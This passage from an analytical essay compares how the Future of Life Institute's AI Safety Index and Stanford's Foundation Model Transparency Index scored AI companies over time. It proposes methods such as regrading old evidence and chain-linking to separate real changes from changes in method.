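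Participation also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that all nine companies had prepared their own reports in 2024, but the researchers had to prepare those for Anthropic and Mistral in 2025. Across the 13 companies, scores were about twice as high for those that wrote their own reports. Some of the gap comes from information that outsiders could not have found, and some probably comes from a general reluctance to disclose. FLI's survey makes it similarly hard to separate these two causes in its grades.

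Wan and colleagues' most controlled comparison uses only the nine unchanged indicators and the companies they had scored before. They found several clear losses in disclosure. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on. The new indicators can't explain these changes. The changes show that some companies became less open about particular things, which is a much narrower finding than a 17-point decline.

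#### The same companies in FLI's Information Sharing domain

| Company | FLI Information Sharing, December 2024 to Summer 2025 | Stanford index, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +2.07 | −5 |
| OpenAI | +2.12 | −14 |
| Google DeepMind (Google) | +1.87 | −6 |
| Meta | +1.00 | −29 |

All four companies rose on FLI's scale and fell on Stanford's, so the two indexes gave opposite impressions of where the industry was heading. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) gave Anthropic a D+ for transparency and OpenAI a D-. By Summer 2025 those grades had risen to an A- and a B.

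Neither set of changes is a fair measure of the trend, since FLI also kept just one of its five indicators. The two indexes cover different kinds of openness, too. Stanford's covers training data, computing power and energy use in detail. OpenAI and Anthropic earned none of its points for computing power, which FLI's domain has no indicator for. Both indexes cover companies' published rules for how their models should behave, and for these Wan and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks and OpenAI 75%.

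The FLI and Stanford ratings differ most on xAI. FLI gave it a C for Information Sharing in Winter 2025, the same grade as Google DeepMind, but its 14 points in the Stanford index tied for the lowest score. FLI gave xAI credit for Musk's public warnings about AI and for answering the survey, neither of which is a Stanford indicator.

### When agreement between ratings is good evidence

Agreement between two ratings is less convincing if one is partly based on the other. Semafor wrote that SaferAI's July 2025 findings aligned with FLI's, but FLI had given its reviewers SaferAI's assessments of the frameworks for that edition of the index. If SaferAI misread a framework, the same mistake could have lowered both scores. FLI also used a Stanford transparency rating as an indicator in the first edition.

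FLI and SaferAI also have personal links. Yoshua Bengio, who graded companies for FLI's first edition, endorsed SaferAI's ratings. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, is one of SaferAI's main funders. People in the same circles may have similar ideas about what a responsible company does, though these links don't suggest that anyone adjusted a score.

It is less of a problem for two ratings to rely on the same company document than on the same judgment of it. Meta and xAI both published frameworks, which anyone can check. SaferAI's founder told Chow in October 2024 that he hoped xAI would publish something within six months, and xAI released a draft the following February. Both groups then raised xAI's score. Their agreement is evidence that xAI's conduct changed, mainly because the draft would be good evidence even without the ratings.

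Agreement is most useful when the two groups judge the evidence separately, cover the same subject over the same period, and haven't changed their methods in a way that would push scores in the same direction. Few of FLI's grade changes have had such a check. For example, Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy from May 2025, so we can't use their results to judge whether the weaker 2026 pledge deserved a B-.

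### How FLI could separate the causes

#### Averaging the returning reviewers separately

FLI could calculate how grades changed among only those reviewers who graded the same domain in both editions. Suppose four people grade a company. Three give it a C+ and the fourth gives it a B, for an average of 2.48. In the next edition, a newcomer replaces the fourth reviewer and gives a C-, while two of the remaining three repeat their C+ and the other gives a C. The overall average falls to 2.08, but the average among the three returning reviewers falls only from 2.30 to 2.20.

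The published score has fallen by 0.40 points. The returning reviewers' average has fallen by only 0.10, from 2.30 to 2.20, and the other 0.30 comes from replacing one reviewer.

This would take almost no extra work, because FLI already has the grades. FLI could also do the calculation for past editions, starting with the fall in Risk Assessment grades in Summer 2026.

FLI would have to protect reviewers' confidentiality, though. If it published the returning reviewers' first average of 2.30 beside the full average of 2.48, anyone could work out that the fourth reviewer had given a B, and the list of panelists would show who had left. Publishing only the change of −0.10 would avoid this, and publishing an average of the changes across several companies would be safer still.

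This method can't tell a stricter reviewer from a worse company, but regrading can.

#### Regrading old evidence

The current panel could grade an earlier edition's evidence along with the new material. Suppose a company scored 2.60 last time and 2.20 now. If the current panel gives the old evidence 2.30, then 0.30 points of the 0.40-point fall came from the panel and 0.10 from differences in the evidence. Those differences may include changes in conduct and newly discovered facts about old conduct.

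A simple test would be to have the Summer 2026 panel grade the empty Risk Assessment sheets that earned DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud a D in Winter 2025. An F would confirm that stricter grading explains the fall.

Regrading requires the old sheets, which FLI has, and more of the reviewers' time. Regrading every domain would nearly double their work, so FLI might choose one domain per edition. It could publish the panel's average as usual, without identifying individual reviewers.

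The main weakness is hindsight, because a reviewer who knows about a later scandal may find it hard to ignore when grading the earlier evidence. FLI could hide the companies' names, but the names of models and policies would often reveal which company it was. FLI would also have to ask reviewers to apply today's standard to the old evidence, since the purpose is to see what changes when the standard stays the same.

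#### A separate score for unchanged indicators

When FLI adds or removes indicators, it could ask reviewers for a second grade covering only the ones that stayed. In Summer 2026, for instance, Current Harms had seven old indicators and two new ones. Suppose a company had scored 2.50 on the original seven, and now scores 2.70 on those seven but 2.30 on all nine. Its published score has fallen by 0.20 because adding the new indicators lowered it by 0.40, which more than offset its 0.20 improvement on the original seven.

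This would have required only one extra letter grade per company from each person who graded Current Harms in Summer 2026, because no other domain's indicators changed. FLI could publish the averages without revealing individual grades. Grading every indicator separately would be more informative, but nine companies and 37 indicators would require 333 grades, compared with 54 domain grades now.

The subscore is useful only if enough of a domain's indicators stay the same between editions. It would have worked poorly for Information Sharing in Summer 2025, just as Stanford's nine unchanged indicators can't represent the other 91. FLI would also have to keep the evidence comparable, because an indicator can keep its name while FLI replaces the tests behind it.

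#### Chain-linking

Statisticians face a similar problem with price indices, because people stop buying some products and start buying others. One solution is to measure a single period with both the old and the new basket of products and use it to join the two series. This is called chain-linking, and FLI could do it whenever it rebuilds a domain:

linked score = overlap score under the old method + (latest score − overlap score under the new method)

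Suppose a company scores 2.00 in one edition. In the next edition, which is the overlap edition, it scores 2.20 on the old indicators and 1.80 on the new ones. In the third edition it scores 2.00 on the new indicators. Its published scores would be 2.00, 1.80 and 2.00, which look like a dip and a recovery. The linked score for the third edition is 2.20 + (2.00 − 1.80), or 2.40, so the company improved both times.

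FLI should add and subtract points, as in this example, rather than link percentage changes as price indices usually do. Several companies have had domain scores of zero, and a percentage change from zero is undefined.

Chain-linking takes the most work of the four methods. FLI would have to collect evidence for indicators it was about to drop, and reviewers would have to grade the rebuilt domain twice. To link the first two editions now, FLI would have to reconstruct what the old indicators would have shown in mid-2025. Reviewers could stay anonymous, since FLI would publish only averages.

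Errors also add up across links, so if each link could be off by 0.1 points, a score carried through four links could be off by 0.4, a full grade step. A linked score also no longer matches the current grading scale, so FLI should publish it beside the ordinary score without converting it into a letter grade.

### The case for changing the indicators

An index with fixed indicators would be easy to compare over time but become less useful. FLI had no indicator for military use while four companies were reversing their bans on it. Wan and colleagues added questions about synthetic training data and AI agents because the 2023 list did not cover them. Companies also learn what a fixed list rewards, and may improve on those items while neglecting everything else.

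Old indicators can also stop being useful for comparing companies once every company meets them. In the 2025 Stanford index, all 13 companies got the points for publishing terms of use and a record of changes to their models.

These are good reasons to update the index, but they don't justify comparing the new scores directly with the old ones. FLI can add any indicators it thinks matter and still ask for one extra grade based only on the indicators it kept. When it needs to replace most of a domain, as it did with Information Sharing, it can either produce an overlap edition or tell readers that the trend starts again.
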